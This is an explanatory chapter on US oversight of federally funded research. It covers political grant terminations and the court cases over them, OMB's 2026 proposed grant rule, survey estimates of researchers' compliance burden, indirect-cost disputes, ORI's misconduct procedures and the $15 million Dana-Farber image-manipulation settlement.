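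These inspections work because a trial leaves records, such as hospital charts, that the researcher did not create for the paper, and because the company needs the FDA's approval. Much laboratory research leaves no such records. The scientist who reports the result may also have written the only notebook, and an inspector who found that the notebook matched the paper would learn little about whether the experiment was well designed.

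### Stopping the money

A funder that discovers a violation can withhold payments until the recipient corrects it, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or end the award, or seek to bar the recipient from future federal money. The Uniform Guidance gives the recipient a chance to object to these penalties and, in some cases, a hearing.

Agencies can also end an award even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. The current guidance lets them do so, as far as the law permits, if an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration often relied on this clause when it terminated billions of dollars in grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

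Mass terminations of NIH grants began early in 2025. *The Bethesda Declaration*, a critical account by Adams, Breeden and other current and former NIH staff, says that the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, carried out the first ones, and that by April NIH's leaders were ordering career staff to terminate grants. It counts 5,522 terminated grants and says the decisions were based on alleged discrimination by universities or on disfavoured words, regardless of how the research was going. NIH later restored some grants under court orders. NSF also cancelled more than 1,000 grants.

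In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that made political control of grants a regular procedure. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), each agency must appoint senior officials, mostly political appointees, who:

- approve announcements of new funding and review awards before the agency issues them;
- use their own judgment and do not "routinely defer" to peer reviewers, whose advice remains only advisory;
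- review existing awards every year for progress and for consistency with the agency's priorities;
- hold the officials who selected the awards accountable.

The order also told agencies to add clauses to grants, where the law allows, that let them terminate "for convenience", a government contracting term for ending a deal even if the other side has done nothing wrong. Where practicable, new grants must require recipients to explain in writing each time they draw money. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Grant Slam* (2025), interpreted the instruction to add termination clauses as effectively conceding that most existing grants did not permit terminations for these reasons.

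In the yearly review, an appointee judges a project's progress and whether it still fits the agency's priorities. The order does not require the appointee to have the specialist knowledge needed to judge progress, though the appointee can judge the fit with priorities without knowing any science.

### The courts divide the cases

Researchers and universities challenged the terminations in several courts. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, the Supreme Court let NIH's terminations stand while the litigation continued. A narrow majority thought claims for the grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. That court can usually award money but cannot order an agency to restart a project. The university normally holds the grant, so the investigator may have no claim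 of her own.

Grantees have done better when they argue that the government punished a viewpoint. In *Trump v. Thakur*, a case brought by University of California researchers, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction for those who had lost grants under two orders against diversity programmes. It sent claims without a First Amendment basis to the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 16 November 2026, as Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) reports. By then, the Fourth Circuit had lifted an injunction against the same orders, and the First Circuit had heard the government's appeal against a ruling that protected Harvard's funding.

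Two laboratories that lose similar grants on the same day may end up in different courts with different remedies, depending largely on the reason the agency gives. A scientist has less to challenge when the agency writes only that a grant no longer serves its priorities than when it names the ideas it objects to.

### The rule proposed in May 2026

On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed adding much of the order to the Uniform Guidance and making the guidance binding regulation. Under the proposal, an agency could terminate an award whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, including when the award did not serve agency priorities or "the national interest". It could also suspend an award, and Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026) gives the limit as 90 days.

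The new terms would apply to new awards and, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), to existing ones whenever an agency added money to them. A scientist with a five-year grant that NIH pays in yearly instalments could therefore become subject to the new termination clause at the next payment.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would require a hearing when an agency acts against a recipient for breaking the rules, but not when it ends an award at its own discretion. OMB reasons that recipients are poorly placed to present facts about an agency's current priorities. This is true, but a recipient may know that stopping the work would waste four years of samples or leave patients without treatment. OMB would let recipients submit information about the cost of termination, but would not require the agency to hear an appeal.

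Some of the proposals could leave the government knowing less. Recipients could charge publication costs to a grant only if a statute required it or the agency approved them in advance, because OMB regards publication as a side activity in many programmes. But for basic research, the published paper is often the main thing outsiders can examine. OMB would also allow agencies, inspectors general and Congress's auditors to add audits only where a statute authorised them. This may make little difference to inspectors general, who already have broad statutory powers. Agencies could still review whether a recipient had complied with its award.

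Critics questioned OMB's authority to do this. Its statutory powers cover financial management and grant guidelines. The National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) explains that nobody had previously interpreted these powers as allowing OMB to bind recipients directly. Senate Democrats argued in July that the proposal exceeded those powers and would weaken Congress's control of spending.

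Congress then passed a stopgap funding law, which the president signed on 2 September, that bars OMB from finalising the rule or anything substantially similar through 11 December 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that agencies can still terminate grants under existing terms.

The block did not stop agencies from trying to make similar changes on their own. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirrored OMB's, and that NASA and three other departments had tried to adopt parts of OMB's proposal. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) also reports that OMB had received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical, and was supposed to respond to them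 before issuing a final rule.

Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported in October that appropriators had discussed extending the block and adding new protections for scientific review at NIH. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. OMB was preparing for another stopgap lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

### Accountability and the unreliable principal

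The government argues first that the money belongs to the public, and that voters can remove a president but not a peer reviewer. The order cites falsified data, results that other scientists cannot reproduce, and repeated grants to the same institutions. OMB adds that grant spending has outgrown the controls on it. It relies on a 2024 report by Republican staff on a Senate committee, which classified 27 per cent of new NSF grants that year as supporting diversity programmes or other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29 per cent in 2021.

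The percentages depend on how the staff classified each grant, and a study of heart disease that also recruits minority patients could be counted either way. But any principal might make the underlying complaint that an agency has pursued goals the elected government rejects. OMB's argument about notice is also reasonable, since a scientist who sees a termination clause before signing can decide whether to accept it.

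The complaints about false and irreproducible results are harder to connect with the remedies. The order calls for applicants to commit to what the administration calls "Gold Standard Science", and for agencies to favour institutions with a record of practising it. But it does not provide for anyone to inspect data, as the FDA does, or to repeat experiments. A political appointee reading a grant application is no better able than a peer reviewer to predict whether a scientist will later fabricate results.

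Adams and colleagues accept that some projects should end early, for reasons such as futility, very poor progress, unexpected harm to participants or misconduct. They object to ending projects over political priorities, which change every four or eight years, because few long studies would survive several changes. Thompson Grants' *Stakeholders Balk at Termination, Award Section Directives in EO* quotes the president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, who likewise argued that biomedical research needs stable and predictable funding.

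Long projects suffer most when funding priorities change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every project has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its money for this reason, and is worthless unless it finishes. A scientist who does five one-year projects in succession can expect to complete 90 per cent of them, while one who spends the five years on a single project has only a 59 per cent chance of finishing. A scientist would have reason to choose the long project only if it were worth about one and a half times as much as the five short ones together.

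Such cancellations also do little to prevent shirking, because careful work does not protect a researcher from a change of priorities. To protect herself, she may choose short projects, avoid certain words in her applications or look for another funder.

A government could change direction and interrupt less unfinished work if it applied new priorities only to new awards and renewals, and ended current projects early only for poor progress, misconduct or danger. Since an R01 runs for up to five years, roughly a fifth of a steady portfolio would come up for renewal each year. A new president could therefore redirect most of the money within one term, though he would have to keep paying for some research he disliked.

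## Counting the cost of compliance

Funders write the monitoring rules, but researchers and universities do most of the work of following them. This work takes time that could go to research, and no government account records it. The best-known estimates of this burden come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), an association of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to simplify grant administration.

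### The 42 per cent

In the autumn of 2005 the partnership invited 23,325 federally funded faculty members at 73 institutions to take an online survey, and 6,081 of them, about 26 per cent, gave valid responses. They reported that administration took up, on average, 42 per cent of the time they spent on federal projects (Rockwell 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*).

The partnership repeated the survey in 2012, inviting 53,428 lead investigators at 111 institutions. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analysed 13,453 responses, again about a quarter of those invited, and again found 42 per cent. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports 44.3 per cent for the 2018 survey, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3 per cent in both earlier rounds.

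The 2012 survey asked investigators to divide their time on federally funded research among five activities.

| Activity | Share of time | Examples given in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% | Designing studies, running experiments, writing papers |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% | Writing proposals and budgets |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% | Applying for approvals, drafting security plans |
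| Administration after the award | 13.6% | Buying equipment, managing staff, complying with regulations |
| Preparing reports | 7.6% | Progress and final reports |

Proposals and reports make up more than half of the 42 per cent. Any funder that chooses between projects and wants to know what happened to its money would require some of both. The other 19 per cent includes buying equipment and managing staff, which a laboratory would have to do even if a private donor paid for everything. Much of the total would therefore remain if Congress repealed every federal research rule.

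Specialised rules add to the load. Schneider and colleagues listed 23 administrative responsibilities, and the average investigator had nearly nine of them. The 6 per cent of investigators with relatively few spent 31 per cent of their federal research time on requirements of all kinds, while the quarter with the heaviest mix spent about 46 per cent. The 15-point gap is a rough guide to how much time the extra responsibilities take, although laboratories that run clinical trials or keep animals probably differ from others in more than their paperwork.

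At least 80 per cent of investigators dealt with project finances, personnel and effort reports, which record the working time charged to each grant. Fewer worked with animals or human subjects, but those who did found the rules especially time-consuming. Almost 80 per cent of investigators with animal-care duties and about 70 per cent of those with human-subjects duties said these took substantial time from research, compared with almost half of those who filed effort reports. These percentages sound worse than they are, because Schneider and colleagues counted "some" time as substantial, although it was the middle answer on a five-point scale.

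### How much the surveys can show

The match between 2005 and 2012 may be a coincidence. Rockwell writes that the 2005 survey excluded time spent writing new and renewal applications, whereas the 2012 survey explicitly included it. Without proposals, the 2012 figure falls to 32 per cent, so the comparable burden might have dropped by about a quarter. But the 2005 survey had a category for work before the award, which included preparing budgets, and many respondents may have counted their proposals there. It is unclear from the two surveys whether the burden rose, fell or stayed the same.

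About three-quarters of those invited did not answer. If the quarter who responded to the 2012 survey lost 42 per cent of their time and everyone else lost 30, the true average would be 33 per cent. The true average could also be higher than the reported one, since the most overloaded investigators may have been too busy to reply. A large sample does not correct this bias, so the statistical significance that Masucci notes for the 2018 rise rules out little except chance. Results for single universities are even less reliable. Leonard (2020), in *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, reports 44.6 per cent for Virginia Commonwealth University, based on 92 investigators.

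The respondents were also estimating from memory, and their hours are hard to reconcile with their percentages. In 2012 they spent half of their working time on research, and 73 per cent of that on federal projects. In a 50-hour week, that is about 18 hours of federal research, with nearly eight spent on requirements. To spend the 12 hours reported for 2018 on requirements, they would have to do 27 hours of federal research a week. Some investigators work that much, but the percentage is probably safer to use than the hours.

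A newer survey provides a check on the length of the working week, but not on the time spent on compliance. For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) e-mailed 130,785 professors at research-intensive American universities in 2022 and 2023. Respondents expected to work about 50 hours a week. Only 3.33 per cent of the professors completed the survey, but respondents' publications and grants differed only slightly from those of the wider population, though medical professors were underrepresented. For about a quarter of the professors who could be matched to public salary records, the reported salary differed from the record by 30 per cent or more. Some of those gaps reflect matching errors, but professors presumably report their salaries more accurately than the hours they spent on compliance tasks such as safety forms.

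Summaries often drop the qualifications. FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, attributes more than 40 per cent of federally funded research time to "regulatory and administrative matters". It does not mention that proposal writing accounted for over a third of this time in 2012, or that the total was roughly 15 per cent of an investigator's working week.

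### What universities spend

Universities also hire staff and buy software to comply. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) collects estimates from the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, for two recent requirements:

- Rules on disclosing foreign ties and other support cost an average of $444,008 in one year at the 116 institutions that received more than $100 million in federal research funds, and $100,202 at smaller ones.
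- NIH's policy on managing and sharing data costs nearly $1.4 million a year at the larger institutions and just over $1 million at the smaller ones.

Universities made these estimates, and they have an interest in showing that rules are expensive. For the larger institutions, the disclosure cost is less than half of one per cent of their federal research money. The data policy is a much greater burden for small institutions, which pay almost as much as large ones to cover far fewer grants. If a college with $10 million in federal research funds faced the average cost, it would spend a tenth of that money on complying, and might reasonably stop applying to NIH.

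The National Academies committee also calculates that 62 per cent of the research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 were adopted or changed between 2014 and 2024. The number of rules is a poor measure of burden, since one rule may require a signature and another a new computer system. The share of time that investigators reported spending on requirements rose by only two percentage points between 2012 and 2018, perhaps because universities hired people to do the rest of the added work.

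### The dispute over indirect costs

Universities recover part of this spending through indirect-cost payments, which cover shared expenses such as buildings, libraries and compliance offices. Each university negotiates a rate with the government. At a rate of 60 per cent, a grant with $500,000 in eligible direct costs brings the university another $300,000.

Since 1991, federal rules have limited the administrative part of a university's rate to 26 percentage points. When an agency adds a requirement, a university already at the limit receives no more money for administration. The agency therefore does not pay most of the cost it imposes, so it has less reason to ask whether the requirement is worth having.

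On 7 February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution an indirect cost rate of 15 per cent, on existing grants as well as new ones. The university in the example would have received $75,000 instead of $300,000. NIH argued that private foundations pay much lower rates and that more of its money should go directly to research. Universities replied that foundations often pay directly for items the government treats as indirect, and that they could not run laboratories on 15 per cent.

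States, universities and medical associations sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts quickly blocked the policy and made the block permanent in April 2025. The First Circuit upheld her decision in January 2026, relying partly on a clause that has been in NIH's funding laws since 2018 and bars the agency from changing how it pays indirect costs. District judges also ruled against 15 per cent limits at NSF and the Department of Energy.

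Congress kept the clause in NIH's 2026 funding law. Stopgap laws normally carry such conditions forward, so the clause should last at least until the stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. The administration can also press for lower rates through the president's August 2025 order on grants, which directs agencies to prefer institutions with lower indirect-cost rates when applications are otherwise equal. Neither approach removes any of the requirements whose costs the payments help to cover.

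### The price of one rule

An official deciding whether to keep a particular form needs to know the burden and benefit of that form, which an average burden of 42 per cent doesn't show. NIH's data policy is a useful example because the agency recently extended it. Since 2023 every NIH-funded project has needed a plan for managing and sharing its data. Previously, Masucci notes, only projects with annual costs of $500,000 or more needed one.

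The cost of writing the extra plans is

hours per plan × number of plans × cost per hour.

Suppose a plan takes 10 hours, an hour costs $100, and the extension covers 10,000 new awards a year. NIH has asked for the plan with the application, and only about one application in five succeeds, so researchers write 50,000 plans at a cost of $50 million, or $5,000 per award. Plans for the successful applications alone would cost $10 million, so NIH could avoid up to four-fifths of the cost by asking only the likely winners for a plan.

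The benefit is

number of awards × reduction in the chance of harm × cost of the harm.

The harm here is the loss of data that another scientist could have used. If each loss forces someone to spend $500,000 repeating the work, the rule's savings equal its cost when it prevents one loss for every 100 awards.

The reduction in the chance of harm is usually unknown. NIH can count the datasets that researchers share, but not how many they would have shared without a plan. It could have found out by first extending the rule to a random half of the smaller grants and comparing what happened to the data from each half.

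The hours in this example are invented, and writing plans is probably the smaller part of the real cost. If each of the 116 larger institutions spends the estimated average on the whole policy, together they spend about $160 million a year on plans, storage and staff. An hour of a scientist's time may also be worth more than what she is paid for it, if she would have used it for research that benefits other people.

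### Ways to reduce the burden

The National Academies committee offered 53 options without ranking them. The options are based on three principles: agencies should harmonise their requirements, match them to the risk involved and use technology to simplify compliance.

Common forms are the easiest to defend because the funder loses little information. A researcher who applies to three agencies could submit the same biography to each. The partnership has already worked with NIH to build SciENcv, an online system for preparing one. The main obstacle is that nobody has both the authority and the motive to make agencies agree. In 2016 Congress told OMB to set up a Research Policy Board to harmonise the rules, but OMB never did, and the authority expired in 2021. The committee suggests reviving the board or creating a permanent career post at OMB, though it concedes that the official would depend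 on agencies' voluntary cooperation.

According to *Downsizing vs. Streamlining* in Issues in Science and Technology, 22 of the 53 options deal with fragmentation between agencies. The article also raises the objection that agencies need expert staff to simplify their rules. The government has been cutting its workforce, and the committee acknowledges that many options require time and money at the start.

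Exemptions based on risk could save more, but only where someone can identify low-risk work in advance. In human-subjects review, some studies are already exempt, others get an expedited review, and the riskiest go to the full board. The committee suggests similar tolerances for small financial transactions. A researcher who classifies her own study has a reason to call it low-risk, so a funder would still need to check a sample of the exempt studies.

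Ending effort reports would affect more people than reforming animal rules, but would probably reduce each person's burden less. In Schneider (2013), *Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey (FWS)*, investigators rated the burden of completing their own effort reports at 2.66 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for preparing an animal-research protocol. The Uniform Guidance already requires only that universities keep records supporting salary charges, not that they use traditional effort reports. Many may keep the reports because they fear an auditor will reject the alternative. Rockwell found that universities often went "beyond the regulations" for this reason, so they may keep a procedure even after the federal rule behind it is removed.

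Technology can add to investigators' administrative work. Rockwell describes web systems that required the investigator to log in personally and enter routine information that an assistant used to handle. In the 2005 survey, 97 per cent of respondents thought that trained staff could do some of their grant management. Respondents in 2012 estimated that adequate help would cut their administrative time by about 27 per cent. Such help would give scientists more time for research, but someone would have to pay the staff.

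There is little evidence on what earlier reforms achieved. In the 1990s the partnership surveyed more than 2,500 faculty members about "expanded authorities", which let universities make more decisions about their grants without asking the agency first. Respondents reported significant savings and said they spent about two-thirds of the saved time directly on research. These results were also self-reported, and some respondents expected other administrative duties to absorb much of the time.

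### What the rules protect

Some burdensome rules protect people who are not party to the agreement between funder and scientist. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The government's own researchers ran the study and published results from it, so neither the funder's supervision nor scientific publication protected the men. The scandal led Congress to pass the 1974 law behind today's system of human-subjects review. A calculation that counted only researchers' hours and the value of their findings would leave out the protection this review gives research subjects.

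Animals can't complain to a funder, which is one reason to regulate research on them. But the Department of Agriculture and the Public Health Service regulate some of the same animal research, and their requirements sometimes conflict, which adds work without clearly adding protection. The benefits of security rules are harder to assess, because the government may never learn which foreign arrangements a disclosure form deterred.

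A funder can often reduce delays without weakening protection for research participants. In Schneider's results, investigators who worked with human subjects rated the burden of preparing protocols and consent forms at 3.50, waiting for the review board's response at 3.00, and making sure that the study followed the protocol at 2.87. The last task protects participants most directly, and investigators found it less burdensome than waiting.

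## Investigating research misconduct under United States rules

Inventing data is one of the most serious forms of shirking, but financial audits rarely catch it. For research funded by the Public Health Service, the group of federal health agencies that includes NIH, the government relies on universities to investigate their own staff. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a small office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then reviews those investigations.

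### From the Darsee case to a common definition

In 1981 a House subcommittee chaired by Al Gore held hearings on fraud in medical research. That spring, colleagues at Harvard caught John Darsee, a young heart researcher, inventing data. His superiors treated this as an isolated lapse and let him keep working for months, until discrepancies turned up in data he had supplied to an NIH study.

Congress told universities in 1985 to set up procedures for handling research misconduct, and in 1989 NIH opened an Office of Scientific Integrity to oversee them. That office belonged to the agency that had paid for the research, and accused scientists complained that they could not properly challenge the evidence. In 1992 HHS replaced it with the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), outside NIH, and Congress wrote ORI into law the following year.

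ORI inherited the case of Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist who published a 1986 paper in *Cell* with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and others. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher under Imanishi-Kari, thought the laboratory notebooks contradicted the paper. Reviews at two universities found no misconduct. Representative John Dingell then held hearings, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks. In 1994 ORI found Imanishi-Kari responsible for 19 counts of misconduct and proposed barring her from federal funding for ten years. An HHS appeals panel heard the evidence afresh and cleared her of every count in 1996.

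Scientists worried about how broadly the government defined research misconduct. The Public Health Service's 1989 definition covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "other practices that seriously deviate" from accepted ones, which might have included unusual but honest work. In December 2000 the White House science office issued a definition for all federal agencies that left out the phrase about other practices.

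Guston describes ORI, like NIH's technology-transfer office, as a boundary organization. It gives members of Congress an office they can question and a record of cases, while scientists are still the first to judge their colleagues, under a definition of misconduct that excludes honest error and differences of opinion. This arrangement took time to settle, as the Imanishi-Kari case shows. For several years, neither side trusted the investigators.

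### What an investigator must prove

The rules are in Part 93 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines the three offences in terms that are still largely in force:

- Fabrication means inventing data or results and then recording or reporting them.
- Falsification means tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research.
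- Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, methods, results or words without due credit.

Under the current rules, eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field, and the scientist must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The university or HHS must prove that misconduct is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

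HHS revised these rules in September 2024. The new version applies to allegations received on or after 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, and universities had until 30 April to submit matching procedures.

The revision defines the three states of mind for the first time. Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026) adds that poor practice alone does not prove recklessness, nor does showing that the scientist should have taken more care.

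This protects many senior scientists. Suppose a professor signs a paper without looking at the raw data, which her postdoctoral researcher invented. If she had no reason to suspect him, she was careless but not reckless. If a student had warned her about his figures and she ignored the warning, she may have been reckless. A professor who never asks questions is less likely to be found guilty of misconduct than one who asks, hears something worrying and does nothing.

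Honest error is a complete defence. HHS originally proposed that universities could accept it only after a full investigation. Universities objected, and HHS dropped the restriction from the final version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). A university can therefore close a case for honest error during its preliminary inquiry, although it cannot find anyone guilty of misconduct at that stage.

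The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests testing a claim of honest error by checking whether most of the mistakes made the data fit the hypothesis. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the fit, ten in a row that helped would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. But scientists look harder for mistakes in disappointing results, so the honest mistakes that get published will tend to favor the hypothesis, and a run of them is weaker evidence of misconduct than this calculation implies.

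The rules cover misconduct that occurred within six years before the allegation, with two main exceptions. One applies when the misconduct could seriously affect public health or safety. The other, called subsequent use, applies when the scientist has continued to benefit from the suspect work within those six years, for instance by citing it in a grant application. HHS had proposed giving ORI the final say on subsequent use, but the revised rule leaves the decision to the university, which must document any finding that the exception does not apply. The exception now refers to the "portion" of the research record in dispute. The rule lists journal articles among its examples of such portions, so lawyers may still argue over whether the exception applies to a scientist who cites only the sound part of an old paper.

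The revision also changed how investigators can use missing records. It is evidence of misconduct if a scientist knowingly destroys records after learning of the allegations, or claims to have them and refuses to hand them over. The 2005 version, reproduced in Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation*, also listed the absence of records as evidence. HHS says investigators may still draw conclusions from other circumstances, but a scientist who never kept a proper notebook now has a better argument.

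NIH and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) apply the same tests to work done with AI. NIH (2026) warns that researchers may commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI tools in ways that depart from accepted practice, and it mentions invented references as a concern. Many researchers know that chatbots invent references, so one who submits a chatbot's list unchecked could find it hard to deny knowing the risk. ORI tells universities that the output of AI-detection software is not enough to prove misconduct.

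### From assurance to appeal

| Step | Who acts | What they decide or do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | University | Certifies that it has misconduct procedures and follows them | Yearly |
| Assessment | University's research integrity officer | Decides whether an allegation is credible, specific and covered by the rules | None beyond "promptly" |
| Inquiry | The officer or a committee | Reviews the evidence and decides whether to investigate | 90 days, or longer with documented reasons |
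| Investigation | University investigators, including relevant experts | Examine the records, interview witnesses and recommend a finding | Start within 30 days, finish within 180 unless ORI extends it |
| University's decision | A senior official | Decides whether misconduct occurred and what the university will do | Within the same 180 days |
| Federal review | ORI | Closes the case, makes its own finding or settles | None |
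| Appeal | An administrative law judge, then the Assistant Secretary for Health | Decide whether ORI's findings and penalties were reasonable | Scientist files within 30 days |

The assurance gives the government its leverage, because NIH cannot release money to an institution without one. ORI reviewed more than 6,000 assurance records in 2025, 62 per cent of them from small institutions. A small institution can file a short statement instead of full procedures if it agrees to report every allegation to ORI. An assurance shows that a university has a written procedure, but ORI learns how well the procedure works mainly by reading the cases the university sends.

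Anyone can make an allegation, to the university or to ORI. If it passes the assessment, the university must promptly secure the relevant notebooks, computers and data. eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* requires it to do so, whenever possible, before or when it notifies the accused scientist, who could otherwise delete files. The 2024 revision lets the university copy data from an instrument that several laboratories share instead of taking the instrument. The university must keep the evidence for seven years after the case ends.

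If an inquiry and an investigation both run to their time limits, the process takes 300 days, including the 30 days between them. HHS lengthened the inquiry from 60 days to 90 and dropped a proposal to make universities transcribe every interview from the start. Investigators don't have to record and transcribe interviews until the full investigation begins. They must also follow up evidence of further misconduct, which can turn a complaint about one figure into a review of twenty papers.

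When several universities are involved, they may run a joint case, but they must choose one to lead it. The lead university should collect records and testimony from the others. They can share a committee and decide together, or leave the decision to the lead university. If new suspects emerge, the investigators can add them without another inquiry, but must write a separate report on each.

ORI then reviews the file. eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* allows it to send the file back to the university, gather more evidence or analyse the data itself. If ORI finds misconduct, HHS can order supervision of the scientist's federal research, ban her from advisory committees, end her grant, seek to recover the money and request retractions. Officials can also bar her from all federal funding, but only under a separate set of rules.

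A scientist who appeals today has fewer rights than Imanishi-Kari had. eCFR's *Subpart E—Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct* limits the judge to the record ORI compiled. The scientist cannot add evidence or demand documents from ORI, and the judge decides only whether the findings are reasonable and free of material error. Before ORI closes the record, the scientist can submit information and meet with ORI, and penalties don't take effect until the appeal ends. But if the university's investigators failed to interview an important witness and ORI didn't notice, the judge cannot hear from that witness.

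### What ORI can handle

An archived staff page listed two dozen people at the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) in March 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025). The office has had five directors in 20 years, often with long gaps between them. It usually announces about ten misconduct findings a year, but it announced six in 2024 and two in 2025, the fewest since at least 2006.

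| ORI's caseload | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Cases closed after a university investigation | 80 | 127 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| University found none, and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| University found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue it | 43 | 82 |

If universities also found misconduct in the cases where the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) did, they found it in 49 of the cases that ORI closed in 2024 (*Annual Report CY 2024*, 2025) and 84 of those it closed in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). ORI made its own finding of misconduct in 12 per cent of those 49 cases and about 2 per cent of the 84.

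ORI may decline a case because it considers the university's penalty sufficient, or because it lacks the evidence or staff to defend a finding on appeal. Its annual reports do not separate these reasons, nor do they reliably show the size of the backlog. ORI reported carrying 38 cases into 2024 and 231 into 2025, although it closed slightly more cases in 2024 than it opened, so it must have changed what it counts.

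When ORI declines a case, the public may never learn of it. HHS proposed letting ORI publish notices of university investigations that ended without an ORI finding, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected. A university can name the scientist once it has reached a final decision, but it may prefer to let her leave quietly. Another university could then hire her, and a reviewer at a private foundation could recommend her next grant, without knowing about the case, so her reputation would not prevent adverse selection as it should.

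The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has since announced more findings, including those listed in *ORI Updates* against a former professor at Rice University and a former postdoctoral fellow at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York. According to ORI, the Mount Sinai finding relied on the school's investigation and ORI's further analysis.

NSF uses the same three offences but gives federal investigators a larger role. Its inspector general is independent of the officials who award grants. The inspector general usually lets the university investigate first, but can also investigate directly and subpoena records, which ORI cannot do. A senior NSF official, rather than the inspector general, then decides on the finding and the penalty. NSF's policy also covers misconduct committed through other people or tools, including AI, as Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research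 Guidelines* notes.

### The Dana-Farber case

In late 2023 Sholto David, who looks for errors in published papers, was blogging about a cancer researcher in New York. He traced co-authors from paper to paper, which led him to the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In January 2024 he published a post about similar-looking images and signs of manipulation in dozens of papers by the institute's researchers, including some of its senior leaders. Dana-Farber soon asked journals to retract six papers and correct dozens more.

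In April 2024 David sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. His complaint covered 95 papers. The court kept it sealed while the Justice Department investigated. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025) reports that the department formally joined the case in December 2025 to settle it.

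Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same picture to represent different experiments, mice or points in time, and some images had been rotated, magnified or stretched. The institute also admitted that another researcher had won four NIH grants with applications that discussed one of his articles but did not disclose that it had similar problems. Dana-Farber received credit for cooperating, and the settlement did not determine liability.

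The case took 20 months from lawsuit to settlement. A former Justice Department lawyer told Retraction Watch that such cases usually take at least three years. But the article behind the four grants, published in 2015 in a journal that anyone in the field could read, was not corrected until 2024. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) quotes one of David's lawyers as saying that most of the evidence had long been in plain sight.

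The two sets of rules treat supervision differently. In the settlement, Dana-Farber admitted that the senior researcher responsible for the 14 papers had not supervised the others sufficiently, and that it had therefore spent grant money on costs the rules did not allow. Under Part 93, poor supervision would not prove misconduct unless the researcher knew of a risk. The Justice Department could instead treat the bad science as improper spending and recover the money from the institution.

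David received $2.625 million, or 17.5 per cent of the settlement. In the inspection game described earlier, a heavier penalty left the amount of shirking unchanged because the inspector gained nothing from the penalty, but here the inspector receives a share. Suppose it costs $10,000 in time to check a laboratory's papers, and a successful suit pays $2.6 million. Checking is then worthwhile if at least one laboratory in 260 yields a successful suit. If settlements doubled, the threshold would fall to one in 520, so bounty hunters would keep searching until misconduct was about half as common.

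Such rewards help expose only some misconduct. They encourage whistleblowers to focus on rich institutions with large grants, and outsiders can spot a duplicated image but not an invented column of numbers. Insiders can detect more. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory technician at Duke University, received $33.8 million after Duke settled a similar case for $112.5 million, though most settlements are nearer $10 million. Some defendants have also challenged the law's whistleblower provisions in court.

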